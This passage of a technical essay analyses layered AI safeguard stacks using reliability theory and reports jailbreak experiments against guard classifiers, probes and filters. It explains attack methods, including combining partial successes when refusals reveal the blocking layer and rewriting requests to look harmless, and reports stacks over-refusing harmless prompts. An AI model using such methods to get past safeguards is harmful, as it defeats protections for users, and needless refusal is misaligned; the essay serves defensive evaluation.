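Littlewood and Strigini accept that attackers' intent matters in some ways. They suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion instead of counting every intrusion alike, because intruders may use a newly discovered hole intensively until the owner closes it. They also accept that the probabilities can be very hard to estimate. There is plenty of data to extrapolate from for vandalism by large crowds, but almost none for a one-off attack by a hostile government. Jailbreakers similarly range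 from people who copy published prompts to a skilled team with a single goal.

They think even rough probabilities can be useful. A model may show that one design is better than another for a wide range of parameter values, and it makes an expert's assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

### Two intrusion detectors

Their main example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for hostile activity and raise an alarm. The owner responds if either detector raises one, so an attack goes unnoticed only if both miss it. Let P(x) be the probability that the next attack is x, and let θA(x) and θB(x) be the probabilities that detectors A and B miss it. If the two detectors miss a given attack independently:

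P(both miss) = Σ P(x)·θA(x)·θB(x) = QA·QB + Cov(θA, θB)

QA and QB are the detectors' average miss rates. This is the Littlewood-Miller equation with attacks in place of ordinary demands. Heavy network traffic could weaken both detectors at once, which would break the independence assumption, so Littlewood and Strigini include such conditions in the description of each attack.

The two detectors with the lowest miss rates may not make the best pair, because the covariance of their misses also matters. Detectors have an advantage over redundant programs here, since many of their misses come from known limits of the detection method, and a designer can often tell from the cues a detector uses which attacks it is likely to miss. With two programs written to the same specification, the designer rarely knows in advance where the bugs will be.

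Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of pursuing diversity. Separation keeps the components away from shared causes of failure, for example by isolating the development teams. At best it achieves independence, and it usually falls short because the components still receive the same inputs. Forced diversity, as in the Littlewood-Miller model, requires the components to differ, perhaps in their algorithms, which makes negative correlation between their failures possible. Tailored diversity goes further by using specific knowledge of what defeats each component to decide how the others should differ.

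A chatbot developer who buys a guardrail classifier from another company gets some separation. Requiring a different architecture and different training data would be forced diversity, and training the classifier on harmful requests that the language model is known to answer would be tailored diversity. Most of the security proposals that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed relied on separation or forced diversity, in the hope that components with unknown weaknesses would not be vulnerable to the same attacks.

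### A bound by class of attack

Nobody can measure θA(x) for every possible attack, but testers can estimate how often each detector misses attacks of a given class. Two detectors cannot both miss an attack more often than either one misses it. Within class i, the joint miss rate is therefore at most the smaller of the two separate rates, QA|i and QB|i. Averaging over the classes gives Littlewood and Strigini's bound:

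P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(class i)·min(QA|i, QB|i)

The bound does not require independence. It holds even if, within each class, one detector misses everything that the other misses. Suppose detector A recognises the signatures of known attacks and detector B looks for unusual activity, with these invented miss rates:

| Class | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | Smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
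| Known attacks | 90% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| New attacks | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Together the detectors miss at most 1.9% of attacks (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). A alone would miss 9.9%, and B alone would miss 19%. The owner can therefore show that the pair is worth having without knowing how dependent their misses are.

The 1.9% depends on the mix of classes, and attackers may notice that new attacks work better. But a weighted average can never exceed the largest number in it, so for any mix:

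P(both miss) ≤ max over i of min(QA|i, QB|i)

In the example this limit is 10%, and it holds even if every attack is new. The limit for each detector alone is its miss rate in its worst class, which is 90% for A and 20% for B. The pair therefore has a lower limit than either detector alone, even when the attacker picks the class.

The guarantee fails once the attacker also selects within a class. B's 10% miss rate for new attacks is an average over the new attacks the testers tried. Perhaps B catches every fast attack and misses every slow one, and one in ten of those attacks was slow. If A misses the slow ones too, an attacker who sends only slow attacks will succeed every time.

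The owner could make slow attacks a separate class, but the largest minimum would then be 100%, a correct limit that is not very reassuring. If the owner keeps dividing the classes, each will eventually contain a single attack. The limit is then the maximum of min(θA(x), θB(x)) over all x, which is never lower than J_max because the product of two probabilities cannot exceed the smaller one.

One useful exception arises when at least one detector's miss rate has a ceiling that holds for every attack in a class, not just on average. Whichever attack in that class an attacker chooses, the chance that a single attempt succeeds cannot exceed the ceiling. Littlewood and Strigini mention the simplest case, a detector that catches every attack of a certain type. Developers of learned safeguards seldom have such a ceiling, because their test results for, say, requests about biological weapons are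 averages over the wordings that testers happened to include.

### Whether the dispute is about probability

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by class, and mention in passing that one reason is changes in "the attack population, which of course is under the control of attackers". In 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed used this point to object to the models' assumption of a fixed demand distribution. They argue that the opponent can see what the layers have in common, so the quantity the developer is trying to estimate changes when the opponent's behaviour changes.

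Reliability researchers had already said much the same. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) concluded that security would never have a fixed operational profile. Attackers abandon approaches that no longer look promising and invent attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined, so an attack once thought impossible can become more likely over time. The researchers were unsure how much this mattered in practice. Nature also produces inputs that engineers could have anticipated but didn't, and the two kinds of surprise may look alike to the owner.

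If the attacker is held fixed, neither side's position rules out the other's calculation. For a given attack method and a given stack, Alotaibi and Ahmed report success rates with confidence intervals, as any reliability engineer would. Their remedy for changing attacks is to state which adversary produced each estimate, since a guard classifier in their experiments let through 3% of attempts under one attack method and 19% under another. Littlewood and Strigini treat P(x) as the owner's present belief, which the owner can revise. The two sides differ over how long an estimate will remain useful. The objection is strong on this point, because a developer usually wants to know about next month's attackers.

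Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how much a change in the mix of demands can weaken a reliability estimate. Suppose a system has passed all its tests, and the tests cover several classes of demand in the proportions expected in use. If those proportions change, the upper bound on the failure rate grows by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio of a class's new share to its share of the tests.

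In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, which gives 95% confidence that it fails on no more than about 0.1% of demands. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, come from the rarest class. If that class grows to 10.2% of demands, the approximate bound rises 51-fold, to about 5%, while an exact calculation gives 4%. If the system also passed another 300 tests from the rare class, the bound after this shift would be about 0.22%.

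Their formula also covers an attacker who might send demands from only one class. The developer would then need about 3,000 failure-free tests in every class, or 15,000 in total, to support the original claim. That is a lot of testing, but it is possible. The formula still assumes that the attacker draws at random within each class, so it has the same weakness as Littlewood and Strigini's bound.

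A more basic challenge comes from the study of terrorism risk. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended conventional methods such as event trees, although a committee of the US National Research Council had argued that adaptive attackers make the probabilities problematic to assess. Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argued that an attacker may learn what the defender expects and respond to it, so the defender's forecast can change how likely each attack is. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, an attacker might avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, which makes the third-ranked attack the most likely.

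Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts that plan's deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Under a conventional analysis, the defender should protect heavily against B because it looks better to the attacker.

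But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker will try A. On average, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives, while defending lightly against both saves 576,000. The conventional analysis leads to a worse choice because it leaves out what the attacker may learn.

Brown and Cox still calculate with probabilities once they have specified what the attacker can learn. They reject the demand for a single probability when the defender does not know what the attacker can learn. In a reply to their critics, they add that a defender who knows less than the attacker may be unable to assign probabilities to the attacker's actions at all. They recommend listing the sets of probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The largest class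 minimum is a bound of this kind, because it allows for every possible mix of classes.

Another response is to model the attacker's decision. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) considers an attacker who observes the defender's security controls before acting. For each set of controls, the defender works out which attack would give the attacker the highest expected utility. The defender is unsure of the attacker's goals and beliefs, so the result is a probability distribution over attacks that depends on the controls.

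For a safeguard stack, this would mean replacing P(x) with P(x | safeguards). Adding a classifier would change the likely attacks as well as the miss rates, and a developer would have to estimate both changes to know how much the classifier helps. But the attacker may have beliefs about how the defender thinks, and the defender's thinking may in turn include beliefs about the attacker. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) suggests that when the defender has no further information, a non-informative distribution can end this regress. That is a sensible way to finish the calculation, but it cannot predict a prompt that nobody has thought of yet.

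### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers often measure how long a system runs before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that time is a poor measure for security, since a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which might include money, elapsed time, skill, and practice on a different system. Some effort takes almost no time, such as a bribe, whose success depends on its size.

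If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the probability that the system withstands an amount of effort e is:

R(e) = P(E > e)

An owner who wants to estimate the chance of a breach within a year also has to forecast how much effort attackers will make in that year. The 1993 paper separates this forecast from the system's resistance to a given effort, because that resistance is closer to a property of the system itself. Separating them removes only one source of change from the estimate. The same amount of effort may achieve very different results when different attackers make it, so a claim about effort still has to describe the attackers.

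If effort means the number of random attempts, and each succeeds with probability q, then the chance of withstanding k attempts is R(k) = (1 − q)^k, as in the earlier calculation. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that the chance of success per unit of effort stays constant. It may fall, because attackers tend to try their best ideas first, or rise, because they learn from failures. Even a failed password guess is useful, because it shortens the list of remaining candidates and the attacker can sell that knowledge. The two tendencies might roughly cancel out, but the researchers left that question to experiments.

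They also ask whether unlimited effort must always succeed. If it doesn't have to, R(e) levels off above zero. For an attacker who would eventually try every reachable input, R(e) levels off at 1 − J_any, the probability that the deployed pair has no shared failure.

The effort a second component adds depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of several internet servers that do the same job. If an attacker has to guess a well-chosen password for each of N servers, the work is N times as great. If all the servers have the same back door, the extra ones add almost no work. If corrupting one server is enough to subvert the whole group, the extra servers only give the attacker more places to start.

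### Three channels with different keys

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, work out a case of this kind in detail. Three sensors report the position of an electric motor to a controller. Each sensor sends its encrypted readings through its own channel, and the controller follows the majority, so an attacker must forge the messages in two channels to deceive it. The keys are built into the hardware, so an attacker can record a few messages and spend years trying to work out the keys.

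Trying every possible key is infeasible with modern encryption, so Gashi and colleagues suppose that a flaw has reduced the possibilities to T keys. The attacker can make t attempts, which would cover a share τ = t/T of the keys. If all three channels use the same key, the attacker's chance of success is τ.

If the keys differ, the attacker's best strategy is to work on one channel until its key turns up and then move to another. The chance of finding the first key on attempt r is 1/T. That leaves t − r attempts, which find another key with probability (t − r)/T. Adding up the possibilities for r from 1 to t gives, for t no larger than T:

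P(two keys found) = Σ (1/T)·(t − r)/T = t(t − 1)/(2T²) ≈ τ²/2

Dividing the attempts equally among the three channels gives only about τ²/3. Each wrong key shortens the list of remaining keys for the channel under attack, so the next attempt there is more likely to succeed than one on an untried channel.

To succeed with probability p, an attacker must try a fraction p of the keys if the key is shared. If the keys are different, the attacker needs √(2p) × T attempts, for p up to one half. The following figures come from these formulas, except the one for certainty with different keys, which requires two complete searches.

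| Chance of success | Attempts with one shared key | Attempts with different keys | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% of T | 2% of T | 100 times |
| 2% | 2% of T | 20% of T | 10 times |
| 20% | 20% of T | 63% of T | 3.2 times |
| 100% | T | 2T | 2 times |

Different keys are most valuable when the attacker can search only a small part of the list. With two different keys, the chance of forged readings stays below one in a million if the chance of finding each key is below about 1.4 in a thousand. But if one key is easy to find, a second easy key at most doubles the work. Gashi and colleagues conclude that different keys substantially strengthen protection that is already reasonably good but add little to weak protection. The mean effort doesn't show this difference, because it is exactly twice as high for two keys as for one.

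Different keys also offer little protection if the encryption product has a fatal flaw, so the designer may want a different product for each channel. Suppose there are five products on the market, and attackers know of such a flaw in one of them. If the designer picks one at random for all three channels, there is a 20% chance that the attacker can both read and forge messages. With three different products, the flaw can affect at most one channel, so the attacker can no longer use it to win the vote. But the chance that the attacker can read at least one channel rises to 60%. Diversity helps when the attacker has to defeat several components, but hurts when defeating one is enough. A safeguard stack resembles the forgery case in this respect, because a harmful answer has to get past every layer.

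The key model assumes that the channels' keys are chosen independently, that finding one key gives no help with the next, and that the attacker can tell when a key is right. In the system that Gashi and colleagues study, each message contains a checksum that is correct only after decryption with the right key. The attacker can therefore find one channel's key before starting on the next. If the attacker could learn only whether two guessed keys were both right, they would have to search up to T² pairs.

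### What feedback is worth to an attacker

The same difference can arise in a safeguard stack. Suppose a stack has two layers, and each independently lets through one candidate prompt in 1,000. On average, one candidate in a million gets past both. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded therefore needs about a million attempts on average.

Now suppose that the stack's replies reveal which layer refused, and that the attacker can keep whatever got a prompt past one layer while changing the rest to get past the other. Each layer takes about 1,000 attempts to get past, so getting past both takes about 2,000. The attacker's work has fallen by a factor of 500, even though the layers and their miss rates are unchanged.

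This calculation needs both assumptions, and either one alone is not enough:

| | Partial successes cannot be combined | Partial successes can be combined |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees only overall success | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Attacker learns which layer refused | about 1,000,000 | about 2,000 |

If partial successes don't combine, knowing which layer refused doesn't help the attacker, because each new prompt still has to get past both layers. If they do combine but all refusals look alike, the attacker can't tell which prompts were partial successes. Each added layer widens the gap between an attacker without feedback and one who can work through the layers one at a time. A third layer of the same strength would raise the average to a billion attempts for the first attacker, but only to about 3,000 for the second.

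Real stacks probably fall between these extremes. If the layers tend to miss the same prompts, an attacker without feedback needs fewer than a million attempts, so feedback saves fewer attempts. A change that helps a prompt get past one layer may also make it easier for another to detect, so changes that each work against one layer may work poorly together. Tailored diversity can make such conflicts more likely.

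Feedback is easier for the provider to control. The stack can give the same refusal whichever layer blocked the exchange, with no scores and no differences in response time that would reveal the layer. The provider can also avoid offering any layer as a separate service on which attackers could practise. Honest users, however, will not learn why the system refused a harmless request.

How well a limit on attempts works depends heavily on these precautions. If a provider holds an attacker to 10,000 attempts across all accounts, an attacker without feedback has about a 1% chance of getting past the two layers, while one who can find and combine partial successes has a more than 99.9% chance.

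## Experiments on a seven-layer safeguard stack

The preceding calculations used invented miss rates because researchers had hardly measured how often the layers of a safeguard stack fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed published such measurements in August 2026. They put seven safeguards around a small language model, attacked them one at a time, and then attacked the whole stack.

### The layers and the attacker

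Five of the seven layers can block an exchange. A likelihood filter blocks prompts that contain a stretch of improbable text, and a token-anomaly filter looks for unusual tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text a language model processes). Two probes read the model's activations, one early in the network and one in the middle. The guard model, a classifier with eight billion parameters, checks both the prompt and the answer.

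The other two layers change how the model answers. A refusal-priming prompt adds instructions that should make the model more likely to refuse. A perturbation aggregator sends the model four copies of the prompt, each with about a tenth of its characters changed, and returns a refusal or a compliant answer, whichever is in the majority. The idea is that an attack prompt will stop working once some of its characters change.

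Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filters and probes so that each would block about 1% of ordinary instructions from a separate collection. Their main target was Vicuna-7B-v1.5, an open-weight model that refuses relatively little, and they repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. Both models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters. They do not claim that the results apply to frontier models or the private safeguards around them. They also do not claim that the results apply to attacks that unfold over a conversation, since each attack they tested was a single prompt.

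The experiments used one benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours, each a kind of help the model should withhold however the request is worded.

The main attacker was a genetic search, a program that varies a pool of prompts over many generations and keeps the better ones. The search targeted a known safeguard and could test candidate prompts against it, and it evaluated a median of 720 candidates per behaviour. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search with three random seeds, which gave 300 attempts against each layer. An automated grader that the search did not use determined which answers were harmful.

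With no safeguard, the search breached Vicuna in 74% of attempts. The guard model cut this to 3% and the perturbation aggregator to 65%. With any of the other five layers, the breach rate stayed between 72% and 75%. Each search against a safeguard started from the prompts the undefended search had produced. The extra search time may explain why some rates are slightly above 74%.

These layers are useful against some attackers. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that carried a standard adversarial suffix, and the middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 behaviours when the request was plain. Neither blocked any of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search.

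Alotaibi and Ahmed use the experiment to separate three easily confused questions: whether attacks on each layer alone succeed for the same behaviours, whether two layers fail on the same prompt, and how often an attacker gets past the full stack.

### Attacking each layer separately

For each layer and seed, the search produces a list of 100 results showing which behaviours it breached. Two layers' lists are strongly correlated if the search breaches the same behaviours in both layers. The correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model, which a designer might take as evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

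But Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared searches they had run against the undefended model with different seeds. The resulting lists correlated at 0.620 on average, although no safeguard was present. The most correlated pair of safeguards, the two probes that read the same network at different depths, exceeded this baseline by only 0.026. The three comparisons behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so this excess is well within the noise.

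This result also does not show that the safeguards are diverse. The undefended runs differed only in their random seed, so the search's randomness alone lowered their correlation from 1 to 0.620. Two identical safeguards would presumably score about the same, because the same randomness would affect their results. A pair that scores near 0.620 may therefore share every weakness, or neither layer may do anything, and the comparison does not distinguish these cases.

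Alotaibi and Ahmed's correction for this randomness supports the same conclusion. They divided each pair's correlation by a measure of how repeatable the two layers' results are, and for eight of the 21 pairs the result was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The observed correlations were already about as high as they could be for an attack with such unrepeatable results. They conclude that the layers are not independent, but that they cannot use this experiment to attribute the dependence to any particular pairing of mechanisms.

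Much of the dependence comes from differences between behaviours. Vicuna readily produces some kinds of harmful help and rarely produces others, whichever safeguard is in front of it. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function describes the same kind of variation, but here the behaviours that are easiest for the attacker are hardest for the safeguards. After Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often attacks elicited each behaviour in the undefended runs, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs dropped from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%.

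They also fitted a model in which the chance that layer d fails on behaviour i depends on only two numbers:

log-odds of a breach = α(d) + u(i)

Here α(d) describes how weak the layer is, and u(i) describes how easily the behaviour can be elicited from the target. For a given behaviour, the layers in this model fail independently, as separately developed programs do in the Eckhardt-Lee model. Difficulty alone predicts an average correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

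Two layers can fail together because they share a blind spot or because some behaviours are easy to obtain. The joint failure rate is the same either way, but the cause affects which changes would help. If the cause is an easily obtained behaviour, replacing one weak filter with a different weak filter will achieve little, and further training of the target model may achieve more.

The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are not good evidence of diversity either, because attacks breached the guard model so rarely that its results were nearly constant, which leaves little for another layer's results to correlate with.

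The same problem affected most of the comparison on Llama-2, where the undefended search breached only about 15 behaviours in 100. After two seeds, the baseline was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result on Vicuna. The third seed lowered the baseline to 0.304, leaving eight pairs above it. The three estimates behind that average ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely to rank any of the pairs. Such correlations are least informative about strong safeguards, which developers would most like to certify.

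Noisy grading adds to the uncertainty. When the automated grader judged the same response twice, its two verdicts on whether the response was a breach differed in 4.7% of cases. It also refused to judge 240 of about 8,000 responses, and a second grader classed 167 of those as breaches. One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, most of them chosen because they were difficult for the grader. The researcher and the grader agreed on 63 of the 80 responses that the grader had judged unanimously.

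But grading errors are probably not the main reason the attack repeats so poorly. Alotaibi and Ahmed split the grader's repeated judgments of identical responses into two sets, and the resulting lists correlated at 0.926, compared with 0.620 for separate searches. Replacing the grader's labels with the researcher's, where both existed, raised breach rates by at most six percentage points and left no pair above the baseline. Errors of this size cannot explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could easily change the order of the weaker layers.

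### Testing the layers on the same prompts

In a deployed stack, every layer receives the same prompt. The covariance in Littlewood and colleagues' equation for a known pair is therefore a covariance over prompts, and attacking each layer separately does not measure it. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from eight searches, one against each layer and one against the undefended model. They ran all seven layers and the undefended model on every prompt.

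| Layer | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Model's own answer returned | Correlation with no safeguard | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early probe | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 793 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 770 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
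| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early probe have a correlation of exactly 1 because both were inactive, not because they share a blind spot. Both passed every prompt to Vicuna and returned its answer unchanged, so each failed whenever Vicuna alone would have failed. The token-anomaly filter and the middle probe did almost the same. An attacker can also push the correlation between two working layers to zero by sending only equally difficult prompts.

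Each layer's correlation with the bare model predicts most of the pairwise results, which therefore add very little to what the layers show individually. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one layer changes how the answer is generated. For those pairs, the correlation between the two layers is within 0.040 of the smaller of their correlations with the bare model. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the bare model in any test of this kind, because without it a tester could mistake idle layers for similar ones.

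The equation is still correct for these layers, and their joint failure rate on the 800 prompts is high. But a designer cannot tell from the correlation whether the two detection methods have the same limits or the thresholds are too lenient. Thresholds can matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the paper, the attacker breached 35% of behaviours against the token-anomaly filter when the filter's threshold was set using the benchmark's own harmless prompts, and 64% when it was set using separate instructions.

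A high block rate also does not show that a layer is useful. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so its results still correlated with the bare model's at 0.965. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but was more useful, because many of those would otherwise have succeeded. Its correlation with the bare model was 0.520.

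These figures come from one seed, so they have no baseline like the one for separate attacks. A single attack method produced the 800 prompts, and another method would produce a different set.

### A comparison of rules and language-model judges

In October 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reported joint misses on shared inputs in a different setting, the protection of AI agents. An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for instance by deleting files or publishing code. Each layer reads an action the agent proposes and decides whether to allow it. One layer consists of 174 hand-written text patterns, and the other four are language models acting as judges.

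The test included 560 actions that the layers should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of them. If those judges had failed independently, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rule layer missed 13.4% by itself, and 1.3% got past both it and one of those judges, very close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently.

The study converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

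n = ln P(all layers miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge was worth roughly a third of an independent layer. Across all the pairs, with referrals to a human counted as misses, two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers. The rule layer and a judge were worth between 1.9 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies brought no clear advantage.

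This is some of the better evidence that layers that work differently fail on different inputs. It does not establish that the layers are independent, because the planned statistical test for independence failed. The result was also weaker on another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases and the pairs of rules and judges fell about midway between complete dependence and independence.

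A layer's independence is also a poor guide to its usefulness. In one of the three source collections, the rule layer missed 53% of the dangerous actions because its patterns did not cover the subject. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules stopped no action that had got past any group of three judges. The judges had already caught nearly everything the new rules caught.

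None of these actions came from an attacker adapting to the layers. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can try to write a harmful action that matches none of them, and would then need to get past only the judges.

### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the genetic search against complete stacks and compared the results with a prediction based on the separate attacks on each layer. For each seed, they counted the behaviours for which the separate searches had defeated every layer, assuming that the stack would hold if even one layer had withstood its attack.

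| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted breach rate | Measured breach rate | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 65.3% | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| Middle and early probes | 67.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67.0% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
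| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation aggregator | 59.0% | 65.7% | 64.7% |

With all seven layers, the predicted and measured rates were both too low for a useful comparison. In the other five stacks, the measured rate was 6.7 to 10 percentage points higher than predicted, and the difference was positive for every seed. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack did better than its strongest layer alone by about seven points, but the predicted improvement was more than 17 points.

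Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, which tests of one layer at a time cannot detect. Interactions are possible, because the priming prompt and the aggregator both change how the model answers. But their prediction method would produce a gap of about the same size even if the layers did not interact.

To see why, consider a stack of two layers that do nothing. The assembled stack is then just Vicuna, and the search breaches 74% of behaviours. The prediction for it would come from two separate searches of the same undefended model, and would count only the behaviours that fell both times. With a breach rate p and a correlation φ between the searches, that share is:

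P(both searches succeed) = p² + φ·p(1 − p) = 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

The prediction would be 67%, seven percentage points below the measured rate, even though nothing in the stack could interact. For some behaviours, one search succeeds and the other fails by chance, and the prediction counts all of them as protected by the stack.

Three of the four real pairs consist of layers that barely affected the breach rate when attacked alone. These pairs had predicted breach rates between 65.3% and 67.3%, with gaps of 7.0, 7.3 and 8.7 points. In the fourth pair, the token-anomaly filter let nearly everything through, so the aggregator was practically the only defense. That stack was breached in 65.7% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for the aggregator alone.

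With six layers, chance failures can lower the prediction more, because a behaviour counts towards it only if all six searches succeed. For a rough estimate, suppose that each behaviour has its own fixed chance of falling to any one search, and these chances follow a beta distribution matching the 74% breach rate and the correlation of 0.62. Six searches of the undefended model would then all succeed on about 56% of behaviours, leaving a gap of 18 points even without safeguards. The real six-layer stack had a gap of only 10 points. The smaller gap may mean that the six layers together made the search harder, which would fit with the stack's advantage over its best layer.

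The results on Llama-2 fit the same explanation. The six-layer stack had a predicted breach rate of 1.3% and a measured rate of 6.3%. The undefended model's breach rate was 14.7% and the correlation between its runs was 0.304, so two undefended searches would both succeed on only about 6% of behaviours. Individual searches clearly missed many successful attacks on this target. In one replicate, the undefended search breached 15% of behaviours, but the prompts from the search against the aggregator breached the same undefended model on 42%.

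The paper's low p-values make it unlikely that the gaps come from the particular behaviours in the sample, but they don't rule out chance failures in the separate searches as the cause. Such failures lower the prediction every time, so they would produce positive gaps for every seed. Searches with the same seed also began from the same undefended prompts, which could have made them more alike than two undefended runs. But the correlations between layers were generally no higher than the baseline, so this seems to have made little difference.

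Alotaibi and Ahmed compare their correlations with the undefended baseline, but they don't compare their predicted breach rates with it. A simple check would be to count the behaviours breached in two or all three of their three undefended runs. Other researchers could also do this, because the result for every behaviour is published.

The advice to test the assembled stack is sound in either case, because predictions from separate searches are too optimistic. The next step depends on the cause. If the layers interact, a developer needs to find which combination is responsible. If the searches are unreliable, more or longer searches against each layer should bring the prediction closer to the measured rate.

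An earlier version of the paper reported a gap in the opposite direction. For the same six kinds of layer on Vicuna, the predicted breach rate was 19%, but the search against the assembled stack found no successful prompt for any behaviour. This result led Alotaibi and Ahmed to suggest that very few prompts may get past every layer at once. They have since recalibrated the thresholds, used three seeds instead of one, and fixed a fault that could make searches against different layers follow the same random path. The gap has changed from minus 19 points to plus 10, so neither figure should be applied to another stack.

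### A different attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate attacks with a second method, in which another language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompts. This method evaluated a median of 24 candidates per behaviour, compared with the genetic search's 720. The correlations led to the same conclusion as before. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.030 above the new undefended baseline of 0.296.

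The breach rates changed much more. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of attempts in which at least one of the two methods succeeded.

| Layer on Vicuna | Genetic search | Attacker model | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 78% |
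| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 77% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 76% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The attacker model did worse than the genetic search against every layer except the guard model, where its breach rate was six times as high. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the genetic search assembles prompts from stock phrases that the guard model recognises, while the attacker model rewrites the request so that it looks harmless. The attacker model's smaller budget makes its result against the guard model more convincing, because extra attempts cannot explain the higher breach rate.

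They note in the guard model's defence that 81% of the attacker model's attempts still failed. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard model seems to have stopped very little of this attack. The refusal-priming prompt, which had made no difference to the genetic search, was the most effective layer against it, with a breach rate of 7%. A developer who tested with only one method would have ranked a different layer first depending on the method.

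The guard model is again the best single layer against an attacker who can use both methods. It reduces the breach rate from 76% to 21%, while the next best layer, the aggregator, reduces it only to 69%. The guard model's earlier breach rate of 3% was too optimistic by a factor of seven, but keeping the guard model would have been the right decision. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength is always specific to a particular stack, attacker and target.

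The paper tests only two attack methods, a small sample of what an attacker might try, and it reports results for the full stack only under the genetic search. The stack's 2.3% depended heavily on the guard model, so it may not hold against the second method. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger change on another pipeline, which had a breach rate of 0% under non-adaptive attacks and 71% under an attack designed for pipelines.

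### The cost in false refusals

Each added layer can also turn away honest users. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this with 100 harmless prompts that the benchmark pairs with its harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8% of them. Adding the refusal-priming prompt raised this to 39%, and adding either the guard model or the middle probe instead raised it to 26%. The probe's threshold was meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but these prompts resemble harmful ones much more closely than ordinary instructions do.

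In the separate tests, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. If the layers had refused independently, the figure would have been 81%, so their mistakes overlapped. For false refusals, overlap is an advantage, because several layers that reject the same harmless prompt inconvenience one user instead of several. Diversity among the layers helps against attackers, but it also means that more harmless prompts are refused.

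The assembled stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts. It refused every prompt that any single layer had refused, plus 23 that no layer had refused by itself. On a separate sample of 400 harmless prompts chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, it refused 398.

The evidence for interaction is much stronger here. Nobody searched for these prompts, so luck in a search cannot explain the extra refusals, and all three replicates gave the same result. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the priming prompt and the aggregator together cause refusals that neither causes alone. But an interaction that makes the stack refuse more often would tend to lower its breach rate, so it cannot explain why the measured breach rates were higher than predicted.

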